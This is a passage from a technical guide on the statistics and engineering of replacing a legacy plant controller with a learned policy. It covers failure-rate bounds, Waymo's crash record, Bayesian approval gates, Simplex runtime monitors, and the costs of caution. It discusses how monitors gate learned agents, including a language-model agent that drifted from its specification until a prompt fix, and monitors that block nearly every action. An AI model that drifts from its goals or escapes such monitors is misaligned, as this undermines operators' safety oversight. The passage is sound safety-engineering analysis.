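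An absolute limit, like the plant's, doesn't depend on how good the legacy controller is, so a dangerous old system can't justify a dangerous new one. But it can also block an improvement. Suppose the limit is one overheating event in 10,000 hours and the legacy controller overheats the plant once in 2,000. A candidate that does so once in 8,000 hours fails the limit, and the plant keeps a controller that overheats it four times as often. The total number of events an absolute limit allows also depends on how many plants run the policy. One event in 10,000 hours is less than one a year on average at a single plant, but a company running the same policy in 1,000 plants would average one every ten hours.

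The remaining approach is to require every precaution whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes. Safety engineers call this reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose an overheating event costs 5,000 units and the candidate causes one every 20,000 hours, which is within the limit. An extra temperature sensor would halve that rate, preventing about 0.22 events and saving roughly 1,100 units a year. If the sensor costs 300 units a year, the operators should fit it even though the plant already meets its limit.

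This approach avoids treating a limit as permission to stop improving. However, it requires estimates of rates that may be too low to measure, and those estimates usually come from the company that would pay for the precaution. The approach also gives no single number for a gate, so operators would normally combine it with an absolute ceiling. Waymo's safety data hub describes a similar standard, the "absence of unreasonable risk". Before the cars carry passengers, Waymo judges each release against this standard through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. It uses crash comparisons afterwards to check that process.

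### The zero-failure rule

Once the operators have a limit, they need to know how much trouble-free running would show that the candidate meets it. Suppose that overheating occurs at random, at a constant rate of λ events per hour. The probability of no events in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n

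The example plant needs about 30,000 hours (3.4 years) under the candidate's control without overheating to bring the upper bound down to one event in 10,000 hours. The gain gate took 78 days, and the candidate was in charge for only 39 of them, or 936 hours. If those hours pass without overheating, the upper bound is 3/936, or one event in 312 hours, which is 32 times the limit.

The test also holds back good policies. A candidate that overheats the plant once in 20,000 hours is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without an event. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one event in 134,000 hours. The operators could reduce these false holds by planning a longer trial that allows some events, but the trial would have to run about 47,000 hours to allow one event and about 63,000 to allow two.

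The two gates differ so much because every day's cost measures the gain, even when nothing unusual happens, whereas an hour without overheating provides very little evidence of safety. A safe policy and a fairly dangerous one would both nearly always produce such an hour. Operators can therefore usually test a gain directly within a season, but they can't test a rare harm directly before the handover. Ten identical plants could accumulate 30,000 hours in 125 days, but those days might all fall in the same mild spring.

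### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because it assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing the difference with 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

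Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. The fleet would need 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its rate is no higher than the reported 77 per 100 million miles, or 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement.

The required mileage also falls steeply when the cars are much safer than human drivers. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than the 2013 rate, a trial of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of success. The figure of 11 billion miles therefore applies only to cars that are slightly safer than human drivers.

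### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number expected if humans had driven the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate counts, and its last row is calculated from the 2013 national death rate.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
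|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag inflated | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Deaths | 3 | Not reported separately | Unknown |

With more than a thousand injury crashes expected, chance cannot explain a fall to 180. But even a record of no deaths over 271 million miles would narrowly miss the 5% cut-off, because a fleet with the national death rate would achieve that about 5.2% of the time. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a significant result. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that no deaths occur over that distance.

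The size of the improvement depends on the benchmark. Waymo's human benchmark is equivalent to 377 vehicles in injury crashes per 100 million miles, almost five times Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 injuries. Waymo's own rate of 67 would look only slightly better than the national figure. However, Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles rather than injured people, includes an estimate of unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. A local benchmark is fairer because crashes are more common in dense areas, but it leaves more choices to the analyst.

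Researchers at IIHS made those choices independently. They removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This agreement makes it hard to doubt that the cars greatly reduce injuries on the streets where they operate.

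In Waymo's breakdown, the reduction varies widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96% and those involving pedestrians by 93%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The counts include all crashes regardless of fault, so they include those in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

### Approve, reject or continue

A confidence bound describes how a test would perform over many repetitions. Some operators would rather know how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a particular candidate is reliable enough. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) presents a gate that uses this strength of evidence to decide whether to approve controllers that land a simulated aircraft.

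A landing passes if the aircraft touches down near the target with both legs on the ground and its vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch are all within set limits. Otherwise, it fails. The controller's reliability is its probability of passing under randomly varied starting positions and disturbances.

The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is believed about the reliability before any test. Jiang and Yang use a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s safe landings and f failures, Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the updated distribution:

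reliability ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

The area of this distribution above 95% is the belief that the controller meets a 95% requirement. The controller passes if this belief reaches 95%, fails if it drops to 5%, and otherwise attempts another landing. No decision is possible before the 30th landing, and testing ends at the 100th.

After n successful landings and no failures, the belief that the true success rate exceeds 95% is 1 − 0.95^(n+1). Ten successes out of ten give a belief of about 43%, and 200 out of 200 give over 99.9%, although the observed success rate is 100% in both cases. With no failures, the belief reaches the 95% needed for approval at the 58th landing. The zero-failure rule requires 59 landings, one more, because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success.

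Jiang and Yang tested 12 controllers saved at different points during training with two learning algorithms. The gate rejected nine of them, all within 32 landings, approved one and left two undecided after 100. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. A rule based only on the success rate would have approved it, but the estimated probability that it met the requirement was just 57%.

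The approved controller reportedly passed after 74 landings, which does not fit the stated rule. With no failures it would have passed at the 58th landing, and with one failure it could not have passed before the 92nd. Its reported belief of 96% corresponds to 99 successes in 100 landings, so approval within the 100 landings is still plausible.

Checking after every landing also raises the error rate. A controller whose true reliability is exactly 95% has about an 8% chance of being approved within 100 landings under these rules, not 5%. Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their gate approves bad controllers over many repetitions, leaving this for later work. They also used a simplified two-dimensional simulator and assumed that landings were independent. The resulting belief applies only to the mix of winds and starting positions in the tests.

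A requirement of 95% still allows one bad landing in twenty. For rarer harms, a uniform prior does not help. If the plant's operators considered every hourly probability of overheating from 0 to 1 equally likely, they would start with a one in 10,000 probability that the candidate met its limit, and would still need about 30,000 hours without overheating to raise that probability to 95%.

### Limiting exposure while the rate is unknown

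Operators who cannot wait 3.4 years can limit the harm by limiting exposure. The expected number of events in a stage is the hourly rate multiplied by the stage's length in hours, so they can assume a pessimistic rate and make the stage short enough to keep the expected number tolerable. Suppose the plant's engineers think the rate could be as high as one event in 1,000 hours, ten times the limit, and will accept 0.1 expected events in a stage. The stage can then last 100 hours, or about four days.

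The gain trial needs 936 hours under the candidate, and at that rate almost one event would be expected in that time. The operators therefore need better evidence about the rate or a way to make each event less damaging. They could, for example, run the trial in cool weather with a spare chiller ready. That would protect the plant but make the trial less informative about August.

A record without events justifies very little growth in exposure on its own. After n event-free hours, the upper bound on the event rate is 3/n per hour, so a stage limited to 0.1 expected events at that rate can last n/30 hours. After 3,000 event-free hours, the operators could add only 100 more. To expand at a useful speed, they need a reason to trust the candidate besides its event-free hours.

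### Adding engineering evidence without too much optimism

Evidence that a system is safe may come from a simple design, a thorough analysis of possible faults or good results in a simulator. Bayesian methods can combine this evidence with operating hours, but the answer may depend on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this problem. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for driverless cars that uses prior knowledge while avoiding optimistic bias.

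In the example plant, suppose that the engineers are 90% confident, before the trial, that the candidate causes at most one event in 100,000 hours. They say nothing about how their belief is distributed above or below that rate. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above the limit of one in 10,000, where a dangerous policy would be hardest to detect. After n hours without an event, the belief that the candidate meets its limit is at least:

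0.9·e^(−n/100,000) ÷ ( 0.9·e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1·e^(−n/10,000) )

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 hours, just under a year, instead of 30,000. The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence. The trial takes about 17,300 hours at 80% and about 32,700 at 50%, which is slightly more than with no prior evidence. At 95%, the candidate would pass without a trial. The engineers' stated confidence therefore needs as much scrutiny as the trial. If overheating occurs even once, the least favourable prior becomes one that puts the 90% at a rate of zero. The event has ruled out that rate, so the guaranteed belief falls to zero unless the engineers can also justify a lower limit on the rate.

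*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), also on driverless cars, argues generally for combining the two kinds of evidence. For some systems, relying on failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing, and most established ways of gaining assurance without such operation can't be used with machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that conservative Bayesian inference could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence in the system is already fairly high.

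The same approach shows how one stage can support the next. Suppose that the engineers are 90% sure that the candidate has no fault that could cause overheating, and have no idea how often it would fail if it does. Before any operation, the chance of an event in the first stage could be as high as 10%. After a clean stage, the worst case for the next one depends only on how long it is compared with the first:

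- if it is equally long, the chance of at least one event is at most 2.6%;
- if it is twice as long, at most 4.0%;
- if it is ten times as long, at most 7.3%.

A fault that caused frequent overheating would probably have been noticed already, and one that causes it very rarely is unlikely to do so in the next stage. The greatest danger comes from faults that cause it at rates in between. Operation without overheating therefore justifies another stage of similar size much better than a sudden large expansion. The risk estimate still depends heavily on the engineers' initial belief, which limits the risk to 10% before the candidate has run.

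### When the record no longer applies

All these calculations assume that past and future operation have the same failure rate. At the plant, 30,000 hours span three or four summers, and over that time pumps wear out and tenants move. Consecutive hours are also correlated, like the paired days in the gain trial, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent hours. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases in which one failure changes the probability that the next run also fails.

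Updates to the policy are a more serious problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires that tests supporting a reliability claim all use the same version of the software. If the plant's operators retrain the candidate every three months, no version runs for more than about 2,190 hours, and the lowest upper bound they can show for its event rate is one event in 730 hours. Adding up hours across versions allows a lower bound but assumes that no update has added a fault. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work on an intermediate approach, which uses evidence from before a change to predict reliability after it, given some prior confidence that the software has no faults.

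Waymo's comparison combines many software and hardware releases. The company notes that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them by release would reduce statistical power. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but it gives no guarantee about the newest release. In Sataua's report, Reimer warns that the current cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

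The evidence also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Waymo's comparison includes only surface streets because the company has few freeway miles so far, and none of its cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The company had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The 271 million miles of evidence from city streets could not show how the cars would handle freeway construction.

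### Near misses

Rare harms take a long time to count, so operators often count a milder, more frequent event instead. At the plant, this could be a server room passing a warning temperature but cooling down before any damage. If one warning in 100 leads to damage under the legacy controller, keeping damage below one event in 10,000 hours means keeping warnings below one in 100 hours. Operators could show that the candidate meets this limit by running it for 300 hours, or less than two weeks, without a warning.

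This shortcut assumes that the ratio of warnings to damage is the same under the candidate, which is doubtful. A policy that saves energy by running the plant warmer may set off many warnings and recover every time. Another may run for months without a warning and then shut down every chiller at once because of a software fault.

Waymo's figures show how much such a ratio can change. About one in 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark involves a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo's cars. An analyst who applied the human ratio to Waymo's 180 injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones, but there were three. The error here was on the cautious side, although this rests on only three crashes. For another system, the human ratio could predict too few serious crashes.

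For cars with a safety driver, the event usually counted as a near miss is a disengagement, when the human takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues studied the trend in Waymo's disengagements over 51 months of public testing, while the company kept updating the software. Disengagements are plentiful, but their number also depends on how cautious the drivers are, so the same car can look worse with a nervous driver than with one who trusts it too much. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers try to correct for this by working out what the car would have done without the takeover. The result is more informative than a simple count, but it depends on how accurately the developers can reconstruct other road users' reactions.

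Repeated near misses are a stronger reason to stop a rollout than a low count is to expand one. A candidate that keeps doing something dangerous has a fault even if nobody has been hurt, while a low count may only mean that the operators are watching for the wrong thing. According to Waymo, the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added any crashes to its safety statistics. California's regulator still judged them "an imminent hazard to public safety."

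## What does the old controller do after the handover?

The example plant would have to run for more than three years without overheating to show that the candidate meets its limit. In the meantime, the operators can keep the legacy controller running beside the candidate, ready to take over before a mistake does damage. They then have to prove that the takeover always comes in time, rather than that the candidate is safe by itself.

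### The Simplex design

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. A high-performance but not fully verified controller normally runs the system. A simpler, trusted controller stands by, and a monitor switches to it while it can still keep the system safe.

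In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that may contain bugs and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The system runs the fast program, checks that its output is in order, and uses the slow one if the output is wrong or late, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

A command to a plant can't be checked as simply, because nobody may know what the correct command is. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the trusted controller could still cope with the state that the command would produce, which is easier to determine. The monitor rejects the command if the controller could not cope, and otherwise allows it even though it may not be correct.

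The Boeing 777 has two sets of flight-control software. The normal software was new and complex, while the secondary software used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the secondary software can keep it stable, even while the normal software is in control.

### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint at that moment. The recoverable set contains only those admissible states from which the trusted controller can keep the system in the recoverable set from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything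 yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Suppose the example plant cools its servers from a tank of chilled water, and the candidate saves energy by switching the chiller off and drawing the tank down:

- the servers use 2 cubic metres of water a minute;
- a restarted chiller delivers nothing for 10 minutes, then 3 cubic metres a minute;
- below 5 cubic metres, the pumps draw in air and cooling stops;
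- the monitor checks the plant every 5 minutes.

The tank loses 20 cubic metres during a restart and must keep at least 5, so with the chiller off, the plant is recoverable only if the tank holds 25 or more. Suppose the level is 32 and the candidate proposes to leave the chiller off until the next check, when the level will be 22. If the legacy controller takes over now, the level falls to 12 and then rises again. If it takes over at the next check, the level falls to 2 and the servers lose cooling. At 22 the tank still holds more than four times the minimum, so nothing would look wrong, and an ordinary low-level alarm set at 10 would sound far too late.

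A common way to choose the switching point is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest possible one-step change in the state. Here that change is 10 cubic metres, so the legacy controller must take over whenever the chiller is off and the level is below 35 cubic metres.

This threshold depends on the assumed figures. If the servers' demand can rise to 2.4 cubic metres a minute, it becomes 41. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model fails when the real system differs significantly from the model, and recommend including a bounded error in the model. Each such allowance makes the plant safer but leaves the candidate less of the tank to use for saving energy.

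Finding the recoverable set takes simple arithmetic for one tank but is very hard for a plant with dozens of interacting readings. Engineers can calculate a region in advance, which makes the live check fast but usually leaves out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the trusted controller from each proposed next state, which needs more computing time and an accurate forecast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off between caution and computation as the main constraint on designing the switch.

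*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback controller in advance. In this type of design, the fallback only proposes a sequence of commands meant to lead to safety, and the monitor checks it. If the fallback cannot find a sequence that passes, the system carries out the last one that did. In a simulated case study, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

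### Switching, correcting or restricting

A monitor can also work as a shield, correcting a single action instead of replacing the whole controller. One version described by Hobbs and colleagues chooses the safe action closest to the candidate's:

minimise ‖u − u_candidate‖² over the actions u that keep the system in its safe set

With 32 cubic metres in the tank, a shield would start the chiller but keep the candidate's pump speeds and water temperature. A Simplex switch would let the legacy controller choose all the settings. The shield interferes less, but the plant may run on a combination of settings that neither controller would have chosen.

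The third arrangement is to limit in advance what the candidate can do, for example by never letting it switch off the last chiller. This needs no live prediction, but a series of permitted actions can still cause harm. If the candidate is allowed to run the chiller slightly below demand and the tank loses half a cubic metre a minute, a full tank of 60 cubic metres would reach its minimum in less than two hours.

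| Arrangement | What engineers must verify | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Switching controllers | The monitor, the switch and the legacy controller's recoverable set | Whether the candidate performs well, and any harm outside the monitor's constraints |
| Correcting single actions | That a safe action always exists and the shield finds it in time | How well the mixture of proposals and corrections performs, and any harm outside the constraints |
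| Restricting the range | That no sequence of permitted actions causes the named harm | Whether the candidate performs well within the range, and whether the analysis still fits the plant |

Sha adds that faults in the new software must not be able to corrupt or delay the trusted parts. If the candidate and the legacy controller share a computer, for instance, a crash could disable both.

This verification does not depend on how the candidate works, so engineers need not repeat it when the candidate changes, as Hobbs and colleagues note. This helps greatly when the operators retrain the policy every three months, since each retraining otherwise restarts the count of trouble-free hours. It helps only with harms that the monitor can detect and the fallback can prevent. If the monitor watches the tank but not the compressor, a new version could still burn out the compressor.

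### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers call these methods run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft, requires designers to identify where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and where a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. They may use the system only where the two regions overlap. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers must cover any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there.

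When the legacy controller serves as the fallback after the handover, the learned policy has to stay in states from which the legacy controller can recover. If the largest savings lie outside those states, the operators have to give up those savings or build a better fallback.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system applies the same idea to a human pilot. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled to level wings and then pulled up at 5g, and it performs that manoeuvre when the predicted path is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

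Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of an automatic collision-avoidance system for aircraft ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. Interference mattered because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot said a single false activation would probably make them do so. To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers treated an activation as justified only if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment to avoid a collision. The operator of a cooling plant faces the same trade-off when deciding how early the old controller should take over, because a wider safety margin prevents late takeovers but causes more unnecessary ones.

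Learned policies have flown behind older safeguards. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 test flights in December 2022 in which AI agents piloted the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and date from the late 1990s, and the upgrades for machine learning left them unchanged. Army Recognition describes more recent flights in which an agent for evading missiles completed more than a hundred test points. These tests support the claim that one safety layer can serve very different controllers. However, the number of test points does not show how often the safeguards intervened, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would fly without them.

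### Passing control without a jolt

Even a timely takeover can do damage if it is too abrupt. Many legacy control loops add up past errors and correct for the total. While such a loop stands by, its commands don't reach the plant, so an error may persist and keep adding to the total. The candidate might be holding a valve 40% open while the idle loop's output is at 100%, and a direct switch would then suddenly open the valve all the way.

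Engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the valve's actual position. Its first command after the switch is then 40%, and its later commands change gradually from there. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful transients and to have the fallback's output ready at the moment of selection. Smooth transfer is also one of the eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list for Google's data-centre cooling.

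Frequent switching causes wear as well. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the threshold for returning control to the candidate well above the threshold for taking it away. This stops a noisy sensor from flipping control back and forth. It helps much less when the candidate keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the candidate always switches the chiller off when it regains control. If it regains control at 35 cubic metres, the chiller restarts every 45 minutes. Raising the return level to 50 lengthens the cycle to an hour, or 24 restarts a day.

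So the tank level alone is not enough to decide when the candidate may return. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control once the system is "safe and stable". Hobbs and colleagues also describe latched designs, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as approval by a human operator. ASTM accepts that returning control may not be desirable in some cases.

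At the plant, a sensible rule for returning control to the candidate would depend on what caused the takeover. After a sudden rise in demand, the candidate could return once the tank has refilled. If its own decisions caused the takeover, or if it has triggered two takeovers in a day, the legacy controller should stay in charge until an engineer has found the reason. The plant can wait because its legacy controller can run everything for months, whereas an aircraft's escape manoeuvre only gets it out of immediate danger.

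### When the candidate hardly acts

A system can also be safe because the monitor blocks nearly everything the new policy proposes. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a language-model agent on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by repeated boiling and condensing. Every five minutes the agent proposed purity targets for the products, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows to reach them.

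For each proposal, the monitor copies the state of the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets, and checks whether it stays within nine limits. If the copy breaks a limit, the monitor uses the last targets it accepted instead. Rosenthal calls the monitor a gate, but it does not decide whether the agent moves to another stage.

Each run lasted an hour and contained 12 proposals. At the normal operating point, the monitor blocked nothing in two of the five scenarios. In the other three, it blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run. The first proposal was the operator's specification, and the monitor replaced every later proposal with it, so the agent had no influence after its first proposal. All ten runs of each scenario gave identical results.

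The main cause was that the upper safety limit was set at 99% purity at the top of the column, the same as the specification, so even a tiny overshoot by the conventional controller counted as a violation. In one scenario, the agent kept proposing the specification, and the monitor replaced the proposal with the same value 110 times. In the other two scenarios, the monitor reduced the typical control error, by about half in one and by 69% in the other. Rosenthal's first suggested remedy is to set the operating target slightly inside the safety limit.

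The column stayed under good control mostly because of the specification and the conventional controller, although the results alone would suggest that the new policy was responsible.

The same thing could happen at the example plant's risk gate. If the monitor overruled the candidate in 11 of every 12 hours, a clean record of 30,000 hours would contain only 2,500 hours of the candidate's own decisions. The record would still show that the plant meets its limit with that monitor in place. For the candidate's own decisions, however, the upper bound would be about one event in 830 hours, and it would cover only hours that the monitor had classified as safe. If the operators then loosened the monitor to give the candidate more control, they would be relying on a record produced mostly by the legacy controller. They should therefore log how often the monitor intervenes, and judge the candidate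 only on the hours when its own decisions were carried out.

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case from simulated robot arms. Their shield removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five of six tasks, but the robot completed none of the six. A forbidden zone lay across the middle of the workspace, and the shield discarded the robot's entire action on at least three-quarters of the steps. Their test counted violations but not completed tasks, so a shield that stopped the robot scored almost perfectly.

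Rosenthal's monitor was more useful at a harder operating point. In six of ten runs without it, the agent treated the drifting plant as its new target and followed it further from the specification. The monitor cut the worst error from 11.46 to 0.77. But it let the first steps of the drift through because each looked harmless over the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too, and none of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to the specification within the hour. A legacy controller that steers back to a known good state would be a better fallback than repeating the last accepted command. Adding one clarifying instruction to the agent's prompt worked better still and eliminated the drift in all ten runs.

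### When the legacy controller can no longer take over

A fallback can stop working without anyone noticing, because it is idle most of the time. Suppose the example plant's chiller ages and now takes 15 minutes to restart instead of 10. The tank loses 30 cubic metres in that time, so the plant is recoverable only if the tank holds at least 35. If nobody updates the monitor, it will still switch to the legacy controller only when the level is between 25 and 35, and every takeover will come too late. This can happen even if the candidate's software and the legacy controller's program have not changed since the engineers approved them.

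The plant can also change. Qin and colleagues point out that rolling a robot's skill back to an earlier version restores its settings, but those settings may no longer suit the environment if it has changed since. A cooling plant has the same problem if it gains a new server hall and its legacy controller is still set up for the old load.

People are often part of the fallback too. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one aircraft design in which the pilot takes over if both the learned autopilot and its automatic backup fail. In a cooling plant, the legacy controller may have depended on operators who knew its faults and when to override it. After two years of watching the candidate run the plant, they will have had little practice, and some will have left. They are also most likely to get control back in difficult conditions, such as a heatwave with a chiller out of service.

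The candidate may also take the plant into states that the legacy controller has never had to handle. If the legacy controller always kept the tank nearly full, it has never restarted from 25 cubic metres, despite its years of reliable service. That record is good evidence that it can run the plant under its usual conditions, but not that it can recover the plant from states the candidate has put it in.

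The best protection is to test the fallback regularly from the states the candidate puts the plant in, first in a simulator and then on a mild day with a spare chiller ready. For example, the operators could hand the plant back to the legacy controller for one day a month. Each day would give up 8 units of savings, for a total of 96 a year, or about 3% of what the candidate saves. The operators would stay in practice, the engineers could measure the restart time, and both would get a fresh comparison of the two controllers' costs.

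## How much does caution cost?

Most of the cost of caution comes while the operators are still deciding whether to trust the candidate. Each day the legacy controller runs during a test, the plant forgoes whatever the candidate would have saved.

### Small gains need long tests

The gain gate needs (2.487 × 20 ÷ Δ)² pairs of days, where Δ is the daily saving the operators want to detect. Halving Δ makes the test four times as long.

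| True saving per day | Pairs needed | Length of test | Savings forgone on legacy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 39 | 78 days | 312 units |
| 4 units | 155 | 310 days | 620 units |
| 2 units | 619 | 1,238 days | 1,238 units |
| 1 unit | 2,474 | 4,948 days | 2,474 units |

The total savings forgone during the test rise as the gain shrinks, because the test's length grows faster than the daily saving falls. A 2% saving is worth having, but few operators would run a 3.4-year trial to confirm it, and the plant would probably change in that time.

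Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a company choosing between versions of a website. When two versions are close, finding the best one can take too long, and stopping early may waste the improvement. But choosing wrongly between two close versions does little harm per day, which a fixed 5% error rate ignores.

### Weighing the two errors

The 5% in the gain gate is the chance of passing a candidate that saves exactly nothing. Feit and Berman (2018) point out in *Test & Roll*, a paper on marketing experiments, that this error has little effect on profit, because if two options perform equally well and switching is free, it doesn't matter which one the company uses.

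The 39-pair test is much more likely to reject a beneficial candidate than to pass a harmful one. A candidate that saves the plant 8 units a day compared with the legacy controller has a 1 in 5 chance of failing, while one that costs 8 units a day more has only about a 1 in 58,000 chance of passing.

The alternative is to compare what the two errors cost:

cost of a false pass = loss per day × days until the operators notice

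cost of a false hold = gain per day × days of delay

The operators should promote the candidate if the probability that it is better than the legacy controller is greater than the cost of a false pass divided by the combined cost of a false pass and a false hold. Suppose the candidate either saves 8 units a day or costs 8 more, and a hold delays it by 180 days, until the next review. A false hold then costs 1,440 units, so the threshold depends mostly on how easily the operators can reverse a false pass.

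| If the candidate is worse | Cost of a false pass | Cost of a false hold | Promote if the chance that it is better exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operators notice after 90 days and switch back | 720 | 1,440 | 33% |
| The same, with a 50% chance of one overheating event costing 5,000 units | 3,220 | 1,440 | 69% |
| They have removed the old controller and are stuck for five years | 14,600 | 1,440 | 91% |

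If promotion is easy to reverse, the operators should promote even a candidate that is more likely than not to be worse, because promotion is then little more than a longer trial. LinkedIn follows similar reasoning in accepting a 20% chance of promoting a risky feature at the early stages.

How long the operators take to notice a mistake is uncertain, because detecting a loss takes as much data as detecting a gain of the same size. They may never notice it unless they keep comparing the two controllers after promotion.

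The 5% gate performs badly by this standard when reversal is easy. If the candidate is equally likely to be better or worse, the average loss from the gate's errors after 39 pairs is about 142 units, nearly all of it from false holds. Choosing whichever controller performed better in those pairs would be wrong about 0.6% of the time in each direction, with an average loss of about 7 units.

The calculation requires a price for every harm. Operators can price a damaged server, but they may reasonably refuse to price an injury to a technician. In that case the risk gate has to stay separate, and the cost-weighted rule applies only to candidates that pass it.

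### Test and roll

Feit and Berman apply the same idea to the length of the test. A company tries two options on equal groups of customers and then "rolls out" the better one to everyone else. A longer test makes the choice more accurate but gives more customers the worse option and leaves fewer to benefit from the result. The most profitable number of customers in each group is:

n = √( (N ÷ 4)(s ÷ σ)² + ( ¾(s ÷ σ)² )² ) − ¾(s ÷ σ)²

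N is the total number of customers, s is the standard deviation of the noise in one customer's result, and σ is the standard deviation of each option's true average under the prior, which is what the company believes before the test. Setting the derivative of expected profit to zero gives 4n²σ² + 6ns² = Ns², and the formula is the positive solution.

For large N, the best test size is roughly √N × s ÷ 2σ, so a population four times as large needs a test only about twice as large. A mistake costs more when it affects more customers, but each extra observation adds less accuracy than the one before. The conventional formula leaves out N and can require more customers than exist. For one advertiser with a million potential customers, it gave a size of 4.8 million per group, while the profit-maximising size was 11,391.

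Feit and Berman used 2,101 past website experiments to set a prior for a site with 100,000 visitors. Their formula calls for testing each version on 2,284 visitors instead of the conventional 18,468. The smaller test chooses the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the conventional test, but yields 476 more clicks overall. A bandit algorithm, which keeps shifting visitors towards the better page, gains only another 136 clicks.

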